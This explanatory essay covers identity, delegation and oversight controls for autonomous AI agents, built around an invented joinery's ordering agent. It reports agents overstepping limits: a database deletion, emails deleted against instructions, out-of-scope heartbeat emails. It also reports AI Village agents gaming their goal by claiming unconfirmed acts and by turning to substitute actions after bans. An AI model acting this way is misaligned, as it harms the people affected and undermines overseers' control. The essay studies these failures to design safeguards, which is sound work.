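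Deleting a document doesn't break the hash chain if the chain covers only the documents' fingerprints. The supplier may still have its own copy of a deleted email, which anyone can check against the fingerprint. Somebody could work out a short text, such as a phone number, by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before calculating its fingerprint prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

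Under this compromise, once the documents are gone, an investigator can confirm that the agent read a particular dispatch notice but may be unable to find out what it said, and a rerun becomes impossible. Instructions and the agent's own notes are therefore worth keeping longer than other text. They are usually short, and the hinge order would have been impossible to explain without one of them. Emails that the agent read but did nothing about are the safest to delete early.

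Dana and her colleagues should also know what the joinery is recording and who can read it. A sensible rule is that people open the second part only for a specific incident or audit, and that the system logs each time they do.

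## Carrying identity and permission along the chain

The joinery's records can show that Dana set up the drawer-runner job and that a subagent placed Monday's order, but the supplier can't read those records and knows only what the agent presents at login. The login therefore has to identify the agent, the person it acts for and what that person has allowed.

### Borrowed passwords and sleeping users

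The easiest way to set up the job is to give the agent Dana's password for the supplier's website. When the agent places an order at 06:02, while Dana is asleep, the supplier's system records it as hers. The agent can also do anything else she can do on the site, such as changing the delivery address, and the joinery can't lock it out without changing her password.

People do this often, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It warns that companies dealing with the public may struggle to tell an agent from its user. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports a broader problem raised at a closed workshop. Most login and logging systems assume that an identifiable human performs each action, and participants warned of a "traceability crisis" as agents take over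 more of those actions.

An API key, which is a fixed password for programs, at least keeps Dana's name off the order. But it doesn't prove who is using it, it usually gives broad access, and people tend to leave it in settings files and logs. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the token it used in a file like that.

When a program requests access to somebody's account, the service normally shows that person a page and waits for a click. The joinery's job runs at 06:00, when nobody there is awake to click, so Dana has to give permission beforehand, and the agent needs a way to prove later that she gave it.

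### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use somebody's account without knowing the password. The program presents a token, usually a short signed statement of who may do what, and until when. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) extends the standard so that programs can trade one token for another. Engineers also call it RFC 8693, its number at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

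The extension distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only Dana, so the supplier can't tell the agent from Dana. Under delegation, the token names Dana as the subject, whose permission it carries, and the agent as the actor using that permission.

For the Monday order, delegation could work like this:

1. When Dana sets up the job, she signs in and approves it. The joinery's login service stores her standing permission.
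2. At 06:00 the main agent uses that permission to obtain a token about Dana, called the subject token. The agent also has a credential of its own, the actor token.
3. The main agent sends both tokens to the login service and specifies what it wants to do and where.
4. The login service checks the tokens against its own rules. Dana's token can include a "may act" entry that names who is allowed to act for her.
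5. The login service issues a new token with Dana as subject and the main agent as actor. The main agent passes it to the ordering subagent along with the order.
6. The subagent sends that token and its own credential to the login service, and receives a token for the supplier's website.

The final token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.joinery.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
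  "sub": "dana@joinery.example",
  "scope": "order:runners",
  "nbf": 1796018460,
  "exp": 1796019060,
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "main-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

This token allows the ordering subagent to order runners from this supplier on Dana's behalf between 06:01 and 06:11 on Monday 30 November 2026. The main agent held the permission before the subagent, and the joinery's login service issued the token. The two long numbers are the start and end times, in seconds since the beginning of 1970. The outer "act" entry is the current actor, and each entry nested inside it is an earlier one.

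This is much better than a shared password, but it has gaps. If the subagent had sent only Dana's token in step 6, without its own credential, the result could only have been impersonation. Even when the subagent sends both, whether the new token names the actor depends on the login service's rules.

The supplier also has to ignore the nested entries when it decides whether to accept the order. The standard by Jones and colleagues makes earlier actors "informational only", so the supplier can't refuse an order just because a main agent it distrusts appears further back in the chain. An investigator can still use the entries afterwards.

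The token doesn't show that a timer started the run or what Dana's instruction was. It would look the same if she had typed the request herself at 06:00, so the log still has to record the trigger.

Withdrawing permission may also not stop a subagent immediately, because a token exchange happens once and leaves no firm link between the old token and the new one. If Dana withdraws her permission at 06:03, the subagent's token may keep working unless somebody has built a way to pass the cancellation along. This is a good reason to make such tokens expire after ten minutes rather than a month.

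### Where agent standards stood in late 2026

RFC 8693 allows a list of earlier actors but doesn't specify how to preserve or check it as it passes from one company's systems to another's. Several people have proposed rules for this. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, some of which reveal the whole chain to later services, while others reveal part of it or only the current actor. An earlier version on the IETF's website (2026) specifically covers agents that call tools or other agents.

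A token can identify the registered software, the person who authorised the action and the program now acting, but existing systems represent these inconsistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a separate place for each and adds a label for the type of actor. A third draft, the IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), would link every agent to a responsible human, but it describes only an overall structure, not a protocol that a programmer could implement.

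All of these are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire unless their authors renew them. McGuinness's April draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June draft by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December. The IETF's notice says to cite such drafts only as work in progress. A deployer can borrow ideas from them but shouldn't expect a supplier's software to work with the result. In mid-2026, Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) found several converging efforts but no ratified standard.

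NIST was also at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to handle authority delegated "on behalf of" somebody, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. It also asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November. The listing still describes the resulting demonstration project as planned. NIST followed its August post with a second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), at the end of October.

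In this project, Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside an organisation that can control both the agents and the systems they use. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The joinery might therefore get advice on managing its own agent, but the supplier would get little help in deciding whether to believe a stranger's agent.

Some usable pieces already exist. In September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which cover how to issue, verify and revoke them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidelines are written for government agencies and cloud providers and aren't specific to agents, but a token stolen from an agent is just as dangerous as any other. In its August post, NIST also recommends an OAuth extension that ties a token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies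 only the token can't use it. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detailed permissions than a short label like "order:runners". With it, the joinery could try to express "no more than 150 a week" in a form that software can enforce.

### Paying while the buyer is away

Google's Agent Payments Protocol deals directly with the sleeping buyer. In the version that Google launched in September 2025, users sign digital mandates, and the type of mandate depends on whether the user is present:

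| | Dana is at her desk | Dana is asleep |
|---|---|---|
| What she signs | A cart mandate for the exact goods and price | An intent mandate, signed in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date |
| What it shows | She approved this purchase | She approved purchases that meet these conditions |
| Who chose the details | Dana, or the agent with her approval | The agent, within her conditions |

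A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the person was present. This is useful because a bank might reasonably treat the two cases differently, and because some of the evidence about who initiated the payment is then kept outside the joinery's own records.

A payment system that enforced an intent mandate capped at £300 a week would have rejected the mistaken order for 10,000 runners. But an uncapped mandate to "keep the runners topped up" would have left the quantity to the model, as Dana's original instruction did. If the agent drafts the conditions and Dana only signs them, the investigator should record both facts. A mandate helps only when the agent pays through a system that checks it. The joinery's supplier sends invoices, so the mistaken order could have gone through without any mandate.

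### Central and decentralised identity

In the token example, the supplier has to trust the joinery's login service. That is reasonable between two companies that trade every week. The joinery can see all its agents in one place and shut one down, and if Dana leaves, Aisha knows where to cancel her permissions. But anyone who breaks into the login service could issue convincing tokens for any agent.

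*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) argues that central identifiers suit agents badly. People can copy or retire an agent in moments, and it may work across platforms that don't trust one another and share no registrar. In the paper's design, each agent creates its own identifier from a cryptographic key. The owner signs a credential that names the agent, the permitted action, a start time and an end time. A blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, holds the identifiers and the list of cancelled credentials.

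At time t, the agent has authority only if every part of this is true:

authorised(t) = owned AND delegated AND (start ≤ t ≤ end) AND NOT revoked

In their example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. They prove that a digital wallet programmed with this rule carries out an act if and only if it is authorised, provided that fewer than a third of the blockchain's computers are faulty or dishonest. The time t is when the blockchain finalises a transaction, not when the agent submits it. If Alice cancels the credential while a trade is waiting, the outcome depends on whether the cancellation or the trade becomes final first.

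The proof covers only acts that pass through the wallet. An order that an agent emails to a supplier never reaches the check, and the joinery's 03:00 complaint would not reach it either. The limit also needs careful wording, because a cap of $50,000 on each trade would permit ten trades totalling $500,000.

The design doesn't remove the need to trust somebody, either. A signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed the credential, but a supplier still needs to know that the key belongs to Dana at a real joinery. Ramil and colleagues identify the humans with existing methods, such as ordinary OAuth logins, so the decentralised design still depends on a central one for that step.

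Ramil and colleagues also want the identity to include a fingerprint of the running model's weights. Nobody can recheck that fingerprint while the agent works, so the design relies on monitoring for changes in behaviour, such as slower replies or more refusals. They acknowledge that a substituted model would pass if its measured behaviour stayed close enough to the original's. Somebody at the joinery could therefore switch to a model that is more inclined to send complaints, and a check that measured only speed and refusals might not detect the switch.

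For a small business with regular suppliers, the central arrangement seems better because it is simpler to run and to cancel. The decentralised one is more useful when agents deal with strangers and no company can vouch for everyone.

### What a valid token leaves open

A valid token proves that somebody granted permission, but not that the user wanted a particular action. The token shown above would have been valid for the mistaken order too, since "order:runners" doesn't limit the quantity. It would also be valid if the agent had taken the idea from a stranger's email. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but an agent's own statement of intent would be weak evidence, for the same reasons that its other explanations are.

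Asking Dana to confirm every act wouldn't close this gap. NIST's August post compares agents that keep asking for approval to a login attack in which criminals send approval requests until the victim accepts one. Yan's participants often approved extra actions when asked, which suggests the worry is realistic.

Long-lasting permissions widen the gap. The sample credential in the paper by Ramil and colleagues lasts from 1 January to 31 December. In a year, a weekly job would place about 52 orders from one act of consent. A heartbeat that runs every half hour would run 4,320 times in just 90 days. By the thousandth run, Dana's approval could be as out of date as any old instruction.

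Identifying agents also exposes the people behind them. From the token above, the supplier learns Dana's name and how the joinery organises its agents. If she used the same agent for private errands, a pharmacy and a bank could each learn that it was hers. Jones and colleagues advise putting as little personal data as possible in a token and allow a pseudonym in place of a name.

Ramil and colleagues let an agent reveal only some of its details to each service, but every disclosure includes the agent's permanent identifier. In their example, the same identifier appears on a trading platform and in a supply chain, so the two could compare records and link the agent's activities. Separate identifiers for each service would prevent this, as long as the joinery kept a private list connecting them. One of the profiles by Prasad and colleagues protects privacy in a similar way by hiding earlier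 actors from later services, so an investigator at the supplier would have to ask the joinery who came before the subagent.

### Setting an expiry date for a standing job

A standing job needs two time limits. The token for a single run should expire soon after the run ought to finish, which for the runner order might be ten minutes. The permission behind it should expire on the earliest of these dates:

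- The day the purpose ends, such as the completion of the Mill Lane kitchen.
- The owner's next scheduled review.
- The day on which the agent, if it used its full allowance every time, would have spent as much as the business could bear to lose without noticing.

The third date takes a short calculation:

longest period = acceptable loss ÷ most the agent can spend per period

Dana's limit is 150 runners a week at £2 each, or £300. If Tom could tolerate £4,000 of unwanted runners, the permission can last 4,000 ÷ 300 = 13.3 weeks, or 13 full weeks. The thirteenth order, counting from the one on Monday 30 November 2026, is on 22 February 2027, so the permission should expire just before the Monday run on 1 March.

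This works only if software enforces the weekly limit. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, one bad order could cost £20,000 in the first week, and an expiry date wouldn't prevent it. For a job that doesn't spend money, the joinery could limit something else, such as how many emails the agent sends to customers or how many files it deletes. A job that could do serious harm in a single run shouldn't have a standing permission.

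Renewal should require the owner to look at the current instruction and a few recent actions, since people are likely to click an "extend" button as carelessly as they approve any other prompt. The login service should warn Dana about a week before the permission expires, because an unnoticed lapse could leave the workshop without runners. If Dana leaves the joinery before then, Aisha should cancel the permission on the day she pauses the job.

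## Testing the claim that a system only acts when prompted

An expiry date limits how long an agent can keep working after anyone last thought about it. Chatbots did nothing until a person typed a message, so they seemed not to need one, and "it only acts when prompted" sounded like a safety property. For an agent, that claim can mean at least four things, and a deployer can check each separately.

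### Four claims in one sentence

In the table, an outward action is one that changes something outside the agent's workspace, such as sending an email, placing an order or deleting a customer's record.

| Claim | How to check it | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent on a day-long task | Agent with a heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computation without input | See how the scaffold calls the model | Holds | Holds | Holds |
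| No run without a person starting it | List every trigger over a month | Holds | Holds, if nobody has added a timer | Fails |
| No outward action without a specific request | Match each action to the words that asked for it | Holds, because it can't act | Usually fails | Fails, unless it can only write drafts |
| No goals beyond the request | Compare each subtask with the request | Mostly holds | Sometimes fails | Often impossible to check |

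The claim about input is true of every language model, so it can't distinguish a safe deployment from a dangerous one.

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent "Move the bookings to the new database" at 09:00, and by 17:00 the agent has changed 60 files, installed several packages and restarted a shared server. The programmer started the run and specified the result, but the agent chose most of the steps, including the restart. The agent may also have started subagents, whose opening messages nobody typed. It seems reasonable to count subagents as part of the same run, as long as they can't keep going after it ends.

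The claim about goals is the hardest to check. A goal here can mean any result that the agent works towards, whatever is going on inside the model. A log can disprove the claim if it shows work that the request neither included nor needed. It can't prove the claim, because an agent that stayed on task may not have come across anything that would draw it off task. The test also needs a request specific enough to compare the work with, and a heartbeat prompt to look for something useful covers almost any work. Agents in AuthorizationBench went out of scope in 19.2% of runs, so nobody should take this claim for granted.

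Whether a person started a system is a separate question from whether it did only what it was asked to do. Summer Yue started her agent herself, and it still deleted emails she had told it to leave alone. A timer that sends Dana's reminder exactly as she wrote it does only what she asked, even though no person starts it.

### What earlier writers expected from waiting

The idea that AI would be safer if it left action to people predates chatbots. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces part of Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

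Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some measure, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the answer for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky expected a very capable tool to be much safer than an equally capable agent, because people could examine its reasoning and it would have no reason to mislead them.

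The safety of tool AI comes from who carries out the action, not from who starts the calculation. By Karnofsky's definition, a program that runs every night and saves a report in a folder is a tool, even though nobody prompts it, while a chatbot that waits for Dana's message and then emails a supplier is an agent. The argument for tool AI therefore barely supports the idea that an agent is safe because it waits for a prompt.

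The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to that idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he distinguished three kinds of system:

- An oracle only answers questions.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for another.
- A sovereign acts by itself in pursuit of aims that may be long-range.

A coding agent that works only on request is a limited version of what Bostrom called a genie, a system that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Bostrom thought a genie seemed more dangerous than an oracle, which only answers questions, and that a genie differed little from a sovereign, which pursues open-ended goals. The second point applies well to ordinary agents, because a command such as "keep the workshop supplied" never ends, so an agent following it never goes back to waiting.

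A genie could describe its plan before acting, but according to the reading group's summary, it won't know which details to mention if it misunderstands what its user cares about.

An oracle isn't safe just because someone has to ask it a question. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, concluded that controlling an oracle presents considerable challenges. People can misuse a correct answer, and an oracle might give answers that steer its users towards easier questions. Bostrom was also wary of tool AIs, because a powerful enough search for solutions could find a dangerous plan that nobody had in mind.

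Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tool AIs won't stay tools. ("Want" refers to pressure on the people who build and buy them.) Part of the argument is that as a model gets better, its owner gains more by removing human approval, because waiting for it takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a model works for ten minutes and then waits ten minutes for a person's approval. Making the model ten times faster reduces the total from 20 minutes to 11, but removing the approval as well reduces it to one.

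Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This doesn't show that the extra performance is worth the risk, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents. But the spread of heartbeats and scheduled jobs is roughly what we would expect from the argument about time.

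Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that safety can come from the limits of the task. A translation service takes in text, returns a translation and stops. However intelligent it is, gathering resources or protecting itself would only waste effort, because it has no aim beyond translating the current sentence. Drexler thought combinations of such services, each limited in scope and duration, could do most of what people want from a general agent.

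On this view, the joinery's nightly invoice comparison, which starts by itself and stops after 20 minutes, may be safer than an open-ended command that Dana types. This depends on somebody making the bounds effective. Drexler expected developers to train systems not to waste effort outside the task. The measured rates of overstepping suggest that training hasn't fully achieved this, so the deployer needs limits that don't depend on the model.

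### Agents with nothing to do

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) records what six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did when given no task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agent could store memories and send messages to an operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It couldn't run code or do anything outside the experiment. At the end of each cycle, the scaffold called the model again with the note the model had just written to itself.

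In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project; in four, it ran experiments on its own thinking; and in seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. In one run, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model invented a search algorithm based on ants, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading the code. In another, an agent using Gemini incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle.

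The paper calls this behaviour spontaneous, but the set-up suggested much of it. Every cycle began with a system prompt that described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to "proactively choose what to explore". Szeider also reports that all the agents developed loops of reflection and planning, although the scaffold supplied a template for both. The agents also couldn't stop early. Each had to produce something ten times, even if it would otherwise have done nothing, so the experiment can't show whether models start work when they have the option of staying silent, which OpenClaw's all-clear code does provide.

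The differences between models are better evidence. With the same system prompt, all six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Opus produced philosophy. This suggests that a model's training influences what it does when the instructions don't specify a task. But there were only three runs per model, and Szeider set the randomness low for every model, which would tend to make repeated runs alike.

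No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its run. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents had almost no means of doing anything alarming. An experiment with realistic tools, several different prompts and a way to end the run would reveal much more.

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a system with real tools that is triggered by the user's absence rather than, as in the older picture, by a person's presence. When the user has been away for more than 30 minutes, the scaffold sends the model a message reporting this, and the agent chooses its own work.

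In the paper's overnight session, the agent had no explicit task but chose from built-in routines for checking the system and improving itself. A policy allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance on the user's machine, and prohibited publishing, payments and destructive changes. The session shows that someone can let an agent choose its task while limiting the damage it can do. Because this is a single demonstration by the system's developers, it can't show how often such sessions go wrong.

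### One goal and hundreds of emails

The thank-you email that angered Rob Pike in December 2025 came from agents with a goal, real email accounts and very little supervision. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message that set AI Village's ten agents to work on 22 December. The agents were to do as many kind acts as possible that week, for a variety of people, and were advised to work in parallel on different things. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

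The message didn't mention email, thank-you notes or famous programmers, but it rewarded quantity, and sending an email is the easiest kind of act for an agent with an email account. On the first day the Claude Opus agent sent 11 emails and the Claude Haiku agent sent 24. By the end of the week the agents had sent hundreds. These figures are approximate because they come from another Claude model's summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

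The transcripts that Willison recovered are firmer evidence for the email to Pike. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Opus reported that it had found his address and typed it in but that its session had ended, and said it was starting another. It typed the subject in the second session and the six paragraphs in the third, then sent the email in the fourth. No person appears in this sequence, which took about six minutes and came three days after the message that set the goal.

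Opus then marked the act as complete because its sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59, although Pike hadn't confirmed anything. Another agent, running on GPT-5.2, made the required confirmation less likely by writing "no reply needed" in the subject line of a thank-you email to an educational charity. In practice, the agents were pursuing a slightly different and much easier goal than the one they had received, and this didn't require anyone to give them a strange or hostile aim.

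The claim that the system acts only when prompted was true of this email in the weakest sense, since each model call had an input. A person had also started the week's work, but nobody had asked for an email to Pike, and the agents' working goal had drifted from the stated one. Following the stated goal strictly might not have protected him either, because an agent could have sent the same email and then waited for him to confirm that he liked it.

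After Sage banned unsolicited emails on 26 December, some agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. According to AI Digest, Sage banned those too, 37 minutes after the first ban. The agents then wrote internal guides to kindness and built a web form on which people could ask for help. Anyone who sets limits by listing forbidden acts has to anticipate every substitute. Listing permitted acts instead avoids this problem, though it will also exclude some good ideas.

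Willison first thought Sage should have disabled the email accounts instead of asking the agents not to use them. He then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for another account, so it needed the instruction too. Sage would still have been safer doing both.

### Why requiring a person at the start still helps

Some of these problems disappear if an agent can't start without a person. A deployer can verify this, unlike most promises about a model's behaviour. Aisha can turn off the heartbeat, the scheduler and incoming webhooks, and remove the tools that create new jobs. She also has to block the agent from using the computer's own scheduler, since an agent that can run commands might set up a timer outside the scaffold. Then she can leave the agent alone for a weekend and check the model provider's bill. If it shows any calls from that weekend, something is still starting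 the agent.

The rule guarantees that a person is paying attention when the agent is prompted. Somebody who types "pay Hallam" on the first of December probably knows whether Hallam still works for the joinery, while a job that has run since March would pay Hallam either way. The person also knows that the agent is running and will probably look at the result.

A rule like this also reduces the opportunities for mistakes and attacks. An agent that runs 20 times a week has fewer chances to misread an invoice than one that runs every half hour. An agent that waits for a prompt also doesn't read strangers' posts at 03:00, when nobody would notice how it responded. After an incident, an investigator usually has a shorter chain of events to trace, because the run began with words a person had just written.

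This seems a good default for an agent with access to payments, customer data or machinery. The joinery would lose some convenience, but Dana could start the invoice check when she arrives and get the same drafts a few hours later.

### Why the wording promises so little

The strongest evidence against relying on the claim is how much can follow from one prompt. People at OpenAI started the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but starting it gave them no control over what the agents did next. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even someone sitting nearby could hardly have stopped it.

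A model running in a loop also fits the literal claim that it only acts when prompted. If a scaffold sends the word "Continue" whenever the model stops, and each call takes ten seconds, the model is called 8,640 times a day, each time with a prompt. The claim is also literally true of two agents that answer each other's messages, since after a person writes the first message, each agent acts only when the other prompts it.

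Requiring a person to press "Continue" wouldn't help much if they had to do it hundreds of times a day. The check would then resemble the approval requests that many of Yan's participants accepted too easily.

Newer designs could weaken the claim further. Shkolnikov proposes replacing some of the rules that people now write into scaffolds with an internal drive that would determine whether an agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing. In a simulation, very small controllers that kept a "bacterium" near food lasted longer and left more copies, though none was told to find food. In one version, the successful strategy was a constant backward push that used no sensors. Shkolnikov hasn't connected such a drive to a language model, so the simulation is weak evidence about present agents. If somebody did connect one, the model could still compute only when it received input, even though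 no person had supplied its current aim.

The case for waiting therefore supports only one control, which is that a person must start every run, in a deployment that somebody has checked. This control doesn't limit how many actions the agent takes during a run or what they are. A deployer who tells customers that an agent "only acts when prompted" should also say who prompts it and how much it can do after a prompt.

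### A substitute for each lost protection

With an ordinary chatbot, waiting for a prompt came with four protections, which agents have to get in other ways:

| What the chatbot's user had | What removes it | Substitute | How to test the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person present | Timers, and runs too fast to follow | Interruption: an alert and a stop command that works during a run | Stop the agent mid-task and see what it still does |
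| A natural end | Loops and standing jobs | An expiry date and an action budget | Try one action after the date, and one over the budget |
| An obvious origin for each action | Prompts written by software or by the model | A complete trace | Ask an outsider to reconstruct a sample |
| No self-chosen goals | Vague instructions, and models that fill the gaps | Tested scope: only kinds of action that the agent has handled well in tests | Run it on realistic cases with dummy tools |

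A stop command has to reach the scaffold, because a message in the conversation may have no effect, as Yue found. It should also stop subagents, clear the queue, pause scheduled jobs and cancel tokens. Some actions finish before a stop command can take effect, so irreversible ones need a separate approval or a delay, such as Railway's 48-hour wait before deletion.

**Action budgets.** The scaffold counts outward actions and holds back any over the limit. The count has to include subagents' actions, or an agent could exceed the limit by delegating. It also has to span multiple runs, because with a cap of five emails per run, an agent on a half-hourly heartbeat could send 240 a day. Spending needs its own limit, because an order for 10,000 drawer runners counts as one action.

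**Tested scope.** Tests are useful, but an agent that runs often needs many of them. Suppose Aisha wants fewer than one out-of-scope email every four weeks, on average, from an agent that wakes every half hour. The agent will run 1,344 times in four weeks, so the rate must be below about 0.07% per run. If it makes no mistakes in n test runs, she can have 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. She would need about 4,000 runs without a mistake, on cases that resemble real nights at the joinery. For a heartbeat, it is much easier to remove the ability to send email.

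None of these fully replaces a person who knows what is happening that morning. The closest substitute is the owner's regular review before renewing a permission.

### A claim that can fail

The joinery could replace "it only acts when prompted" with this:

*Every outward action follows from a dated instruction by a named person, under a permission still in force, within its action budget and tested scope. A named person can stop the agent within one minute.*

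The first sentence gives a weekly score:

score = outward actions that meet every condition ÷ all outward actions

Aisha should take the total from the mail server and the suppliers' accounts, so that an action missing from the agent's log counts as a failure. The stop command needs a separate test.

This example covers an invented week, from Monday 23 to Sunday 29 November 2026. The agent has a heartbeat every half hour and is scheduled to order drawer runners on Monday and check for late deliveries every weekday. Dana also sends it 18 messages, each of which starts a run. The agent is limited to five outward actions per run and 15 per day.

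| How the run started | Runs | Outward actions | Specifically requested | Met every condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's message | 18 | 22 | 15 | 21 |
| Scheduled job | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Heartbeat | 336 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 25 | 36 |

All 360 runs began with an input, so the weakest version of the old claim holds for every run. A person started only 18 runs, or 5%. Of the 40 outward actions, 25 were specifically requested, counting requests in Dana's standing instructions.

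The new score is 36 out of 40, or 90%, so the replacement claim was false that week. The four failures have different causes:

- The agent told a customer about a new fitting date that came from a memory file with no edit history. Nobody could find out who had written it.
- On Wednesday it chased a delivery for the Mill Lane kitchen, which the joinery had finished on Tuesday. The permission should have ended with the job, but nobody had entered the completion date.
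- During two heartbeats it went beyond acknowledging suppliers' messages, which Dana had allowed and Aisha had tested. It disputed an invoice in one email and asked for a discount in the other.

The Mill Lane email would have passed if the only condition had been a specific request, because Dana had asked for exactly that kind of message. But 12 of the 15 actions without a specific request met every condition. They included acknowledgements to suppliers and routine steps in larger tasks that Dana had set.

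On Thursday Dana wrote "sort out tomorrow's fitting", and the model tried to send seven emails. Because of the budget, the scaffold sent five and saved two as drafts. Dana sent one draft herself and deleted the other, so neither counts as an action by the agent.

Aisha tested the stop command on Friday while the agent was working through a list of dummy emails. The last email went out 20 seconds after she pressed the button, well within the limit. One successful test doesn't prove that the command always works, so she should repeat the test after each upgrade and while a subagent is running.

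She can fix the first two failures by keeping old versions of the memory file and by linking each permission to the joinery's list of open jobs. She also has to choose whether to limit the heartbeat to writing drafts, which would have stopped both bad emails but delayed the six harmless acknowledgements until Dana had time to send them.
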